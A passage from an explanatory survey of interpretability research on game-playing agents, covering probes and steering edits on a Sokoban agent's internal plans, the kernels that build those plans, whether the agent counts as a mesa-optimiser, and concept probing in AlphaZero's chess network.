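The labels describe the future, so they change with every move. After the first push, the box's original square gets the label "never" in both grids, because neither the player nor a box will use it again. The labels show where the box will go, but if there were four boxes, they would not show which one the agent will push first.

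### What the probes found

Bush and colleagues collected 3,000 episodes, or about 107,000 moves, and trained one probe for each concept at each layer. Each probe has 160 parameters and receives only the 32 activations at the square it labels. They tested the probes on another 1,000 episodes.

Since most squares have the label "never", they used F1 scores instead of accuracy. For a given label, let $P$ be the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and $R$ the share of the squares with that label that the probe finds. Then

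$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The macro F1 is the average over the five labels. The table gives this average, worked out from the scores for each label.

| Input to the probe | Agent's approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
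| Layer 3, 3 by 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The baseline in the first row is very weak because it receives only the type of one square, such as "wall" or "box", which gives almost no information about where a box will go. The 3 by 3 baseline is fairer, but a probe on a single square of the network still performs much better. Seeing the neighbouring squares helps the raw-board probes much more than it helps the probes on the network. This suggests that the network has already gathered the relevant information from around the board and stored it at the square it concerns.

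The agent does not seem to represent its plan as a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on a whole layer at once to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. These probes had 10,240 parameters but did only slightly better than the same probes trained on the raw board. This result shows that a probe can fail on this network even when the concept concerns the agent's own future.

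Taufeeque and colleagues found similar results on the hard levels, which the agent can't solve greedily. Their probe for box directions correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 moves ahead. They also used the probe to check their account of pacing. Its F1 score was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes without a loop. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per move during loops and by 0.60 outside them. Part of this difference may be because a poor plan has more room to improve.

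### How the plan grows

If the network builds its plan step by step, the decoded plan should improve while the agent stands still. Bush and colleagues held the agent in place for five moves in 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. In all three layers, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later behavior more and more accurately over the 15 ticks.

They then built levels to test how far ahead the agent has to compute. The agent starts next to a box, which it can push onto a target at the entrance to a corridor. This earns a point immediately but seals off another box and target at the far end. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14. In the decoded plans, a path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once the path reached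 the entrance, the agent planned to push the first box out of the way instead.

This is hard to explain by a fixed set of danger patterns, but it fits a computation that moves along the corridor at about four squares per thinking step. Such a computation doesn't have to compare alternatives, though. A network that only marks reachable squares, spreading outwards from the box, would also need more time for a longer corridor.

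Bush and colleagues drew the decoded box directions as arrows on the board at each tick. In some levels the arrows spread forwards from a box, and in others backwards from a target. Often several chains of arrows grew at once, and when a chain from a box met one from a target, they formed a complete route. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time and is efficient when both are known. It suits Sokoban well because the boxes and targets are obvious places to begin.

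The arrows also changed in ways that look like evaluation. In one level, they ran through a corridor that the agent would have blocked by pushing the box into it, then switched to a longer route. In another, the arrows led two boxes to the same target until one chain turned towards a different one. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of an episode, the arrows rerouted around it. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five examples shown. Arrows also appeared on boards with no player, though on some of them they later vanished.

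This evidence is qualitative. Bush and colleagues show five examples of each pattern, in levels they designed to make the plans easy to see, and don't count how often each pattern occurs. Taufeeque and colleagues describe contrary evidence from a level in which the agent tries forever to put two boxes on the same target.

### Editing the plan

To find out whether the agent acts on the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues added the probes' own vectors to the network's memory. If $g$ is the list of 32 activations at a square and $w_k$ is the probe's vector for label $k$, they replaced $g$ with

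$$g' = g + w_k,$$

which makes the square look more as if it had label $k$.

They built 200 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it can push a box to a target by a short or a long path. Without interference, the agent takes the short path. The edit added "never" to the squares of the short path at every move, and added a direction at the first square of the long path until the agent or the box had taken that step. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long path. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates in per cent, averaged over five sets of vectors.

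| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe vectors worked much better in every case, but the random vectors did surprisingly well. For the agent's path in layer 3, the random vectors' results had a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points across the five sets, so some of them must have worked often. The agent had only two ways to go, so almost any disturbance along the short one may send it down the other. The edit to the box's route in layer 3 is the most convincing result, because random vectors almost never had the same effect.

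The researchers' edit marked only the first square of the long route. In their examples, the probes then decoded a plan that followed the route to the end, so the network had apparently filled in the rest.

Another experiment used the edits to improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues made 200 more levels with a corridor that the agent seals off by mistake. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps and most of them with enough thinking steps. Adding a single direction at the corridor's entrance, as if the backward path had already reached it, let the agent solve levels without thinking steps. Damage to the network could explain why an agent takes a detour, but it is much less likely to explain why the agent solves a level that it otherwise always fails without thinking steps.

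Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on about 24,000 positions from hard levels. They changed the activations $h$ only as much as needed to raise the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p^\top h),$$

where $p$ is the probe's vector for the new direction. They also set the scores of the other labels to zero. Edits to a box's direction worked in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. They argue that this is fairer, because the agent often refused a push that would have left the box stuck. Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% with three tries.

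The low figures for the agent's direction seem to conflict with the 98.8% in the table. Differences between the levels probably explain much of the gap. When two paths lead to the same boxes, the agent can take either, but on a hard level its next push largely determines where it must walk. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent follows its plan for the boxes first and uses its plan for its own movements as secondary guidance. When they stopped editing, the agent usually dropped the imposed plan and formed a better one.

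They also tested whether the plan depends on board size. The network's final layers accept only the board size used in training, so the researchers replaced those layers with probes that read the next move from each square and a simple rule that combines the probes' outputs. They did not retrain the recurrent layers. The modified agent solved some levels three to four times as large as any it had trained on. It solved zigzag mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on all larger ones.

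### When the plan appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved the network every million moves for the first 50 million of training and fitted new probes to each version. Versions with better probe scores also solved more additional levels when given five extra thinking steps. The researchers take this as a sign that the extra steps improve the decoded plans.

Many things improve during early training, so two of them can easily rise together without one causing the other. The labels also depend on the agent's later moves, which are hard to predict from any representation when the agent is poorly trained. The versions that benefited from thinking steps were also those whose decoded plans improved during these steps, and this more specific comparison is slightly better evidence of a causal link.

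### Does this count as planning?

There is strong evidence that the agent represents future pushes and acts on them, but it is less certain whether it evaluates plans. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't do this. They looked for a representation of how good each plan is and found none. The number of thinking steps the agent needed for a level was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They acknowledge that the agent may still search in some other way. It may instead keep a single plan and repair the parts that don't work, which would explain the changing arrows even if the agent never compares complete plans.

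On a stricter view, planning requires an explicit model of the environment. The agent MuZero, for example, learns a model of its game and runs a search algorithm on it before each move. By this standard, the Sokoban agent does not plan, regardless of the probe results. Guez and colleagues object that a network could learn to imitate a planner like MuZero almost perfectly, and ask whether it would make sense to deny that such a network plans.

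Bush and colleagues drop the requirement for an explicit model but still require the agent to predict consequences. They argue that the network's grid of future moves and pushes serves as an implicit model. The grid is at best a partial model, because it doesn't give the order of the pushes and so doesn't determine what the board will look like ten moves from now. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) reports filters in the weights that encode changes in position, which could also be evidence for a model.

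### Other networks and another game

The agent's memory has one place for every square of the board, which suits this kind of plan unusually well, so Bush and colleagues repeated parts of the study on other networks. One was a ResNet with 24 blocks of convolutional layers and no memory. It computes everything afresh at each move, so it can't use thinking steps, but its successive blocks could serve the same function as ticks. Probes for box directions improved up to about the tenth block and probes for the agent's directions up to about the sixteenth, as if the network first computed the pushes and then its own path. In two of the four levels shown, the arrows formed a successful plan by the tenth block.

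The researchers could also steer the ResNet by making edits with the probes' vectors, but only after making the vectors four times as strong. These edits worked very well in the first block, where the probes were less accurate than in later blocks. Bush and colleagues guess that early plans are easier to change because later blocks still build on them. Taufeeque and colleagues also found box plans in a smaller ResNet, where a probe on all layers together reached an F1 score of 84.5%.

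The results on Mini PacMan, a simplified Pac-Man with randomly generated mazes, are much weaker. Bush and colleagues trained an agent with the same recurrent design and found little sign that it represented approach direction, the concept that had worked in Sokoban. A probe could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 moves, and the decoded paths often led to a power pill or an edible ghost. But the researchers chose this concept after others had failed, used a fairly small dataset and did not try to steer the agent. The result therefore shows at most that some information about the agent's route is decodable.

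They say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. They also sketch a way to test a Breakout agent by probing for the bricks it will remove with its next ten hits, watching whether a planned hole grows through the wall, and then editing the plan so that the agent digs somewhere else. This test would address the old question about tunnels more directly than any heatmap.

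## Sokoban: how the weights build the plan

Probes can decode a plan from the Sokoban agent's memory, but they don't show how the network computes it. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined each memory channel and then the weights between the channels. They used the agent whose pacing the same group had studied, which has 96 channels across its three memory layers.

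Channels affect one another through kernels, which are 3-by-3 grids of weights. To update a square, a kernel multiplies the values on that square and its eight neighbours by its nine weights and adds the results. If only the weight for the left-hand neighbour is large, the kernel copies the pattern one square to the right. A kernel can move information at most one square at a time.

### Path channels

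Most of the channels turned out to have a recognisable meaning.

| Group | Channels | What the values mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions |
| Next action, on one square | 4 | The agent's next move, marked where the agent stands |
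| Next action, everywhere | 4 | The agent's next move, marked on the whole board |
| Entities | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown |

The researchers call the 59 channels in the first three rows path channels. If a "box right" channel has a high value on a square, the agent will push a box from that square to the right. A route is a chain of such values on neighbouring squares. Many channels store a square's value one place above or to the left of that square, and some use negative values where others use positive ones.

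Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. The agent needs both kinds when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. If the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another down from it, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel on that square, while a long-term channel stores the later "down" push. Once the first box has moved on, the suppression ends and the "down" push passes into the short-term channel. The probes could not have revealed this, because their labels recorded only the next push from each square.

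To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from five facts about the current board and twelve about future moves. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations. The correlation was only 0.21 when the regression used the current board alone, so these channels carry information about the future. The labels fit the combined channels less well, with a correlation of 0.48, not much above the 0.40 for the unlabelled channels.

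Another test measured how much the agent depends on what these channels store. The researchers cleared a group of channels by replacing their stored values with the values the network computes from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. This erases what the group built up over earlier moves but keeps what the network can work out within one move. Clearing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, and clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Part of that gap could come from the difference in group size, so the researchers also cleared 37 randomly chosen path channels. This lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times as much as clearing the 37 other channels.

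### Building a route, tick by tick

The main steps fit into one simplified update rule. Let $p_a(x)$ be the value on square $x$ in the box channel for direction $a$, and let $d_a$ be one step in that direction. At each update,

$$p_a(x) \leftarrow s\,p_a(x) + f\,p_a(x-d_a) + b\,p_a(x+d_a) + t\sum_{c\neq a}\bigl[p_c(x-d_c)+p_c(x+d_a)\bigr] - k\sum_{c\neq a}p_c(x) + e_a(x).$$

The rule merges the three layers and leaves out the gates, the parts of the network that decide how much of each signal gets into the memory. The terms do the following:

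- $s$ keeps part of the old value.
- $f$ extends a route forwards. If the agent pushes a box right from the previous square, the box lands on this one and will probably go on to the right.
- $b$ extends a route backwards, from a square to the one before it.
- $t$ lets a route turn. It is smaller than $f$ and $b$, so routes go straight until something stops them.
- $k$ makes different directions on the same square suppress each other.
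- $e_a$ comes from the image of the board. It is positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles.

The board below illustrates these terms. B is the box, T is the target, and # is a wall. Walls also surround the board. The diagram leaves out the player and every direction except right (>) and down (v). A plus sign means both directions are active, and x marks a negative value in the "right" channel. For simplicity, routes grow by one square per tick.

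```
board            tick 1           tick 2           tick 3
.  .  .  .  .    .  .  .  .  .    .  .  .  .  .    .  .  .  .  .
.  B  .  .  .    .  +  .  .  .    .  +  >  .  .    .  +  >  >  .
.  .  #  #  #    .  .  #  #  #    .  v  #  #  #    .  v  #  #  #
.  .  .  .  T    .  .  .  >  T    .  .  >  >  T    .  >  >  >  T

tick 4           tick 5           tick 6           tick 7
.  .  .  .  .    .  .  .  .  .    .  .  .  .  .    .  .  .  .  .
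.  +  >  >  x    .  +  >  x  x    .  +  x  x  x    .  v  x  x  x
.  v  #  #  #    .  v  #  #  #    .  v  #  #  #    .  v  #  #  #
.  >  >  >  T    .  >  >  >  T    .  >  >  >  T    .  >  >  >  T
```

At tick 1, the encoder, which first processes the image, marks the starting points. It gives the box's square a positive value for both directions and marks the square to the left of the target "right", because a push from there would put a box on the target. In the real network, these first marks are already a few squares long.

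During ticks 2 and 3, the box's two routes grow forwards and the target's route grows backwards. By tick 3 a complete route exists. Two pushes down take the box to the bottom row, where the target's route begins. Bush and colleagues had noticed that the decoded plans resemble bidirectional search, and the kernels are the mechanism behind this resemblance.

The route along the second row reaches the edge at tick 4. Pushing right from the last square would drive the box into the wall, so the wall produces a negative value there. The kernels that extend a route spread negative values as well as positive ones, so over the next ticks the negative value moves back along the row and erases the dead end. By tick 7 it has reached the box's square, where the plan changes from "right" to "down". Targets also produce negative values, which stop a finished route from extending past them.

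The real network can be faster than this, since each of its three layers can extend a route by one square. In one level with two equally good routes, both were visible by the second tick of the first move, and the agent had settled on one by the third tick of the second move.

The kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, so they amount to part of a model of the game. But the network works out routes for each box separately and has no single representation of what the whole board will look like later. This may be why the agent can get stuck trying to put two boxes on the same target.

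### From the route to a move

Besides a plan for the boxes, the agent needs a plan for its own movement. One kernel copies the "box down" pattern into an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square to where the agent has to stand. The agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box.

Four other channels then pick out the planned move on the agent's square. The network spreads the highest value in each of these channels over the whole board, and the final layers read the move from the result. After the move, the encoder detects the agent and the box in their new positions and writes values there with the opposite sign to the plan's, which deletes the part of the plan that the agent has just carried out.

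### Testing competition and backtracking

A small calculation shows how one of two competing directions comes to dominate. Suppose "down" has a value of 1 on the box's square and "right" has 0.9. At each update, each direction keeps half of its own value and is reduced by a fifth of the other's, which is close to the average weights at the end of training. After one update the values are 0.32 and 0.25. After three they are 0.043 and 0.009, so "down" has gone from 11% larger than "right" to about five times as large. After the fourth, "right" is negative. Both values shrink because the example leaves out the extension kernels, which keep reinforcing a route that is still viable.

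Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes. With the network intact, only the slightly stronger route was still active after a few moves. When they set the kernels between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes stayed active. This is a strong result because they predicted the effect from the weights and changed only the connections in question.

The suppression seems to arise early in training. The researchers measured it with

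$$\frac{\text{self}-\text{cross}}{|\text{self}|+|\text{cross}|},$$

where "self" is the average weight from a direction to itself and "cross" the average weight between different directions. The measure rose from −1 to +1 by about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the training run. That looks like a sudden change, but the measure equals +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, however small they are. The weights themselves went on growing long afterwards.

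To study backtracking, the researchers used a large level in which the route growing back from the target first takes a wrong turn and hits a wall. Negative values spread back from the wall, the route took the other branch, and its two ends connected. When the researchers reran the level and made the negative values at the wall positive, the network's route went straight through the wall.

They repeated the test on 512 levels, in cases where a planned move had lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest the second figure is lower because short-term channels also turn negative for other reasons, such as competition between directions. But the edit both removes the negative value and adds a positive one, which the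 extension kernels would use to strengthen the route anyway. Setting the neighbour to zero would have tested backtracking alone.

### Stronger weights for larger boards

The agent trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall. With its final layers replaced by probes, it can also play on larger boards, but it fails when the routes get too long. It solved the level with the wrong turn at 20 by 20 squares but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. It failed on the largest version because the values in the path channels faded as the route grew and were too weak to extend it beyond 10 to 15 squares.

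They therefore multiplied the kernels that update the memory by 1.2, without retraining. The agent then solved the level at 40 by 40. It also solved zigzag mazes up to 25 by 25, whereas before it had failed on those larger than 15 by 15.

The factor has to fall within a narrow range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extension passes on 85% of a value, so only 9% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the 85% to 102%, and the route no longer fades. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 119%, and every value grows, including those on wrong routes. With a factor of 1.4 on the 40 by 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, and the values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

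The repair is evidence that long routes fail because the signal fades. It is weaker evidence for the role of the extension kernels, because the researchers scaled all the kernels that carry the memory forward. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels did not work as well, which suggests that the other channels also help maintain long routes.

### Why single channels steer better than probes

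If the labels are right, writing a different direction into the channels should redirect the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues tried this on 10,000 moves and compared the results with those of their earlier probes. In both cases, an edit counted as a success if the agent took any of the alternative moves they tried to impose.

| Edited part | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, everywhere | 99.7 |
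| Next-action channels, on one square | 98.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Probe for box directions | 82.5 |
| Probe for agent directions | 20.7 |

For boxes, the channels' advantage over the probe is small. The margins of error (2.1 points for the channels and 2.5 for the probe) overlap, and the probe's figure comes from harder levels. The channels did much better for the agent's own movement, but even there they succeeded only about half the time. This is at least partly because the test included moves that push a box, which these channels don't determine.

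A probe that predicts well can still steer poorly, because it is trained only to predict. It can rely on any channel that varies with the plan, including one that merely copies another or one that holds a move for much later. Adding the probe's vector to the memory then changes all these channels, although only some of them affect the next move. The shifted channels probably make this worse, because a probe reads and edits every channel at the same square, while many channels store the relevant value one square away. In the probe study, Taufeeque and colleagues suggested that steering also suffers because editing one square leaves contradictory information on the surrounding squares.

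That study also tried sparse autoencoders, which had given mixed results on Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers trained them on the 32 activations at each square of a layer and found some features with a clear meaning, but single channels already represented all of these. For the agent's next move, the autoencoder features had F1 scores 5.9 percentage points lower on average than the channels. The gap was largest for "left" (76.2% against 85.1%). For features that marked targets, the scores were almost equal.

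This comparison doesn't show that autoencoders fail to find plans. The four channels it used for the next move mark that move on the whole board after the network has chosen it. Linear probes did about as well as those channels, so a better method had little room to improve on them. The network's design may also favour single channels, because its gates multiply activations channel by channel, which encourages separate channels for different directions during training. A network without such gates might mix the directions, and an autoencoder could then be more useful.

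### Is the agent a mesa-optimiser?

The researchers also claim that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that is itself an optimiser. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is also an optimiser, since it searches for weights that earn more reward. A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one used in training, which could lead to goal misgeneralisation.

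A mesa-optimiser must search internally, so useful behaviour alone doesn't qualify. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. Their 2019 example of a DQN that had learned by itself to search through future moves was hypothetical. *Pacing Outside the Box* called the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimiser on behavioural evidence alone. The same researchers' later probe study found no clear sign of the required internal search.

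The weights are better evidence that the network searches. Several partial routes exist at once, obstacles weaken some of them, and competition between them leaves one. The experiments on competition and backtracking show that the network relies on these steps to choose a route. This counts as search even under the probe study's definition, which allows the competing plans to be partial.

Showing that the network represents an objective is harder. The researchers argue that the strength of a path acts as its value. The agent loses 0.1 points for each move in training, so its objective ought to favour short routes, but path strength doesn't measure length. They showed this by giving the network two unfinished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both had two squares left, the network chose the longer one, which connected with higher activation because it ended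 in a straight line. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The agent usually takes short routes, but only because they tend to connect first.

Taufeeque and colleagues see this as a harmless difference between the learned objective and the reward. But it could also mean that the network has no objective in the required sense, only a procedure that joins boxes to targets and keeps the strongest connection. The network's value output estimates future reward, but it probably does so by counting the squares in the plan, and the researchers don't report that the estimate influences which route the network chooses.

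An earlier experiment shows that a simple procedure may be enough to meet the definition. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network trained on labelled examples to draw the route between two points in a maze. It spreads positive values from the two points and negative values from the dead ends until only the route is left. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but considers it of little use for studying more capable optimizers. The Sokoban agent must handle several boxes and choose between routes, but its range of goals is also narrow.

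In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the agent a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser but credit it with only "sort of a value function". In the abstract of the revised paper, published in 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a "planning-like algorithm" and part of a transition model. This more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The case that the agent has an objective would be stronger if an edit could change which routes it prefers in general, for example by making it favour long ones, without anyone drawing a route by hand.

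### What remains unexplained

The 21 unlabelled channels matter on some difficult levels, and the researchers suspect these channels help choose between routes. The account doesn't explain how the agent decides which box to push next, or why it sometimes pushes one box partway, switches to another and then returns to the first. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can change the plan it chooses for no apparent reason.

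The kernels are also less regular than the update rule suggests. Averaging them over many pairs of channels gives a clear pattern of forward and backward extension, but most individual "box down" kernels do not show it. The averages describe what the kernels do together, though the network may also use the irregular parts.

Nearly all the detailed work concerns one network. To see whether others had learned the same method, the researchers trained four more from different random seeds and labelled their channels automatically. They found between 28 and 36 box- and agent-movement channels in each, compared with 38 in the main network under the same procedure. All four had similar extension kernels on average, and most showed competition between directions. The automatic labels were only roughly accurate, with an F1 score of 73.7% on the main network. The researchers don't report repeating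 the edits on the other four, so the evidence for a common method comes from similarities in the weights.

All five networks share a design that suits this game. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) describes a planner built from very similar parts. It has one channel per action, kernels that represent where each action leads, and a step that takes the highest value across the channels. Repeating these operations carries out value iteration, a standard planning algorithm that updates each state's value from the values of the states it can lead to. Nobody assigned such meanings to the Sokoban agent's channels, but its layers already applied small kernels to a grid repeatedly, so training could easily arrive at something similar.

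Other recurrent convolutional networks seem to develop plans too. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the probing method of Bush and colleagues to several Sokoban agents. A four-layer network had a more complete plan at first than a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves and solved almost as many levels. This is consistent with planning that can continue from one move to the next, but the study decoded the plans without tracing them to the weights. These networks also have a grid-shaped memory. A transformer, or an agent in a game where actions don't move things from square to square, might plan differently or not at all.

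## AlphaZero: human chess concepts inside a self-taught player

Finding plans in the Sokoban agent was surprising because its design contained no search. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, has a built-in search. Researchers can study its neural network separately to see what it has learned. Chess is well suited to this because players have spent centuries naming what makes a position good or bad.

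AlphaZero's network receives a position, along with the seven before it, and outputs a probability for each move and a value that estimates the result of the game. The other part of the program, Monte Carlo tree search, follows promising moves and replies until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, gets the network's value for that position, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. In training games, AlphaZero did this 800 times per move and favoured the moves it had examined most. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the result of the game, so the next search started from better predictions. Only part of AlphaZero's strength therefore lies in the network, and explaining the network explains only the program's initial assessment of a position, which the search may overturn.

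### Probing every layer throughout training

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) looked for human concepts in this first impression. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so any such concepts it had must have come from the game itself.

Their concepts were functions that assign a number to a position. "Has both bishops", for example, gives 1 or 0. Many of the functions came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose evaluation was written by hand. That evaluation scores features such as material (the pieces each side has), mobility, king safety and threats, and combines the scores into a total. The researchers wrote another 116 functions, including one for whether a pawn is pinned to its king.

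They computed these concepts for positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the network's activations on the same positions. The network has 20 blocks of convolutional layers, and each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in total. A probe with that many weights can easily overfit, so the researchers used sparse probes. For a concept with a continuous value, the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ minimise

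$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\bigl(w^\top z_n + b - c_n\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $z_n$ is the list of activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ is the concept's value there. The second term penalises every nonzero weight, so the probe ends up using only a small share of the activations. Yes-or-no concepts had a similar probe that outputs a probability.

The researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept at each block, using many versions of the network saved over a million training steps. The results for each concept form a grid of network depth against training time. The grid includes two baselines, the raw board at depth zero and a network with random weights at step zero. A third baseline, with random labels, scored zero everywhere.

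The table gives the patterns for some of the concepts.

| Concept | Where and when probes could decode it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Poorly at first, then much better after 16,000 steps |
| Whether the player can capture the opponent's queen | Increasingly well over the first few blocks |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Increasingly well through the whole network |
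| Stockfish's score for threats | Best in early blocks, then much worse in later ones |
| Number of one side's pieces | Everywhere, including the raw board |
| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Poorly everywhere |

In the longer preprint of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report an $r^2$ above 0.75 (1 would be perfect) for the total score from the tenth block onwards, in versions trained for at least 64,000 steps. Probe scores for many concepts started to rise around 32,000 steps. In the trained network, the scores typically rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off, so the second half of the network probably selects moves or computes things not on the researchers' list.

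Most of the concepts that the probes failed to find concern pawns, but the network may still represent them. Suppose one channel marks the opponent's queen wherever it can be captured. A probe needs a weight for each of the 64 squares to use this channel fully, but the penalty favours keeping weights only for the squares where queens are captured most often. The probe's score would then understate the information in the channel. This may affect pawn concepts more, because pawns are the most numerous pieces.

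McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often midway through a queen exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search plays exchanges out to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so it would help for its network to account for the next capture.

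### From concepts to the value of a position

To relate the concepts to the network's output, the researchers fitted a simple formula to its value estimate:

$$\hat v = \tanh\bigl(w^\top c + b\bigr),$$

where $c$ is now a list of concept values and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. When $c$ contained only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled near the values that chess books give these pieces, after about 128,000 steps. With Stockfish's broader concepts, material received weight early. King safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps.

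The formula approximates the value output but, like the weights of a Tetris formula, doesn't show how the network computes it. A different kind of evidence supports the order in which the concepts appeared. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, examined games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. Kramnik judged that the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material crudely and that the version at 32,000 steps evaluated it soundly. In Kramnik's view, the main improvement over the next 32,000 steps was in king safety.

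### Human openings and AlphaZero's openings

The network's opening moves also changed quickly in this period. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the total probability it gave to four standard replies to 1. e4 (White moves the king's pawn two squares) rose from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network could recognise good openings once it had the necessary concepts. The timing fits this explanation, but many things improve during that time, and nobody removed a concept to see whether the openings got worse.

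They also compared the network's opening moves with five centuries of human games, using entropy to measure variety:

$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log_2 p_m,$$

where $p_m$ is the probability of first move $m$. White has 20 possible first moves, so choosing among them at random gives $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits. The untrained network started there and fell to an average of 2.86 bits, about as much variety as seven equally likely moves. Human play went the other way. Recorded games from before 1800 have an entropy of only 0.33 bits, because nearly all of them begin with 1. e4. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top players was 1.87 bits.

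The contrast is less striking than it looks, because a network with random weights is bound to start with maximum variety, whereas even the oldest human records come from people who already knew how to play. Only 135 of those records date from before 1800. AlphaZero's training games also included deliberate randomness, which kept some probability on every move. McGrath and colleagues say the reason for the difference is unclear.

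In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Of four separately trained networks, two gave one of these replies, the Berlin defence, a probability of around 90%. The other two gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred the alternative. Yet the grids of probe scores looked much the same when the researchers repeated them on a second network. Networks with similar decodable concepts can therefore play differently, and an explanation of one network's opening may be wrong for another.

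### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has already written down. McGrath and colleagues also tried matrix factorisation, the method used on CoinRun, and found some readable patterns, such as a count of the opponent's pieces that can reach each square. Most patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero's search to find new concepts. They reasoned that when the search rates one line of play above another, something in the network's activations should distinguish the two.

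They started from positions in AlphaZero's own games where two late versions of the network, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each position they took the line that the search preferred and a line that it had rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be a layer's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of the rejected one. The concept vector $v$ is the solution to

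$$\min \sum_i |v_i| \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ \ge\ v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t.$$

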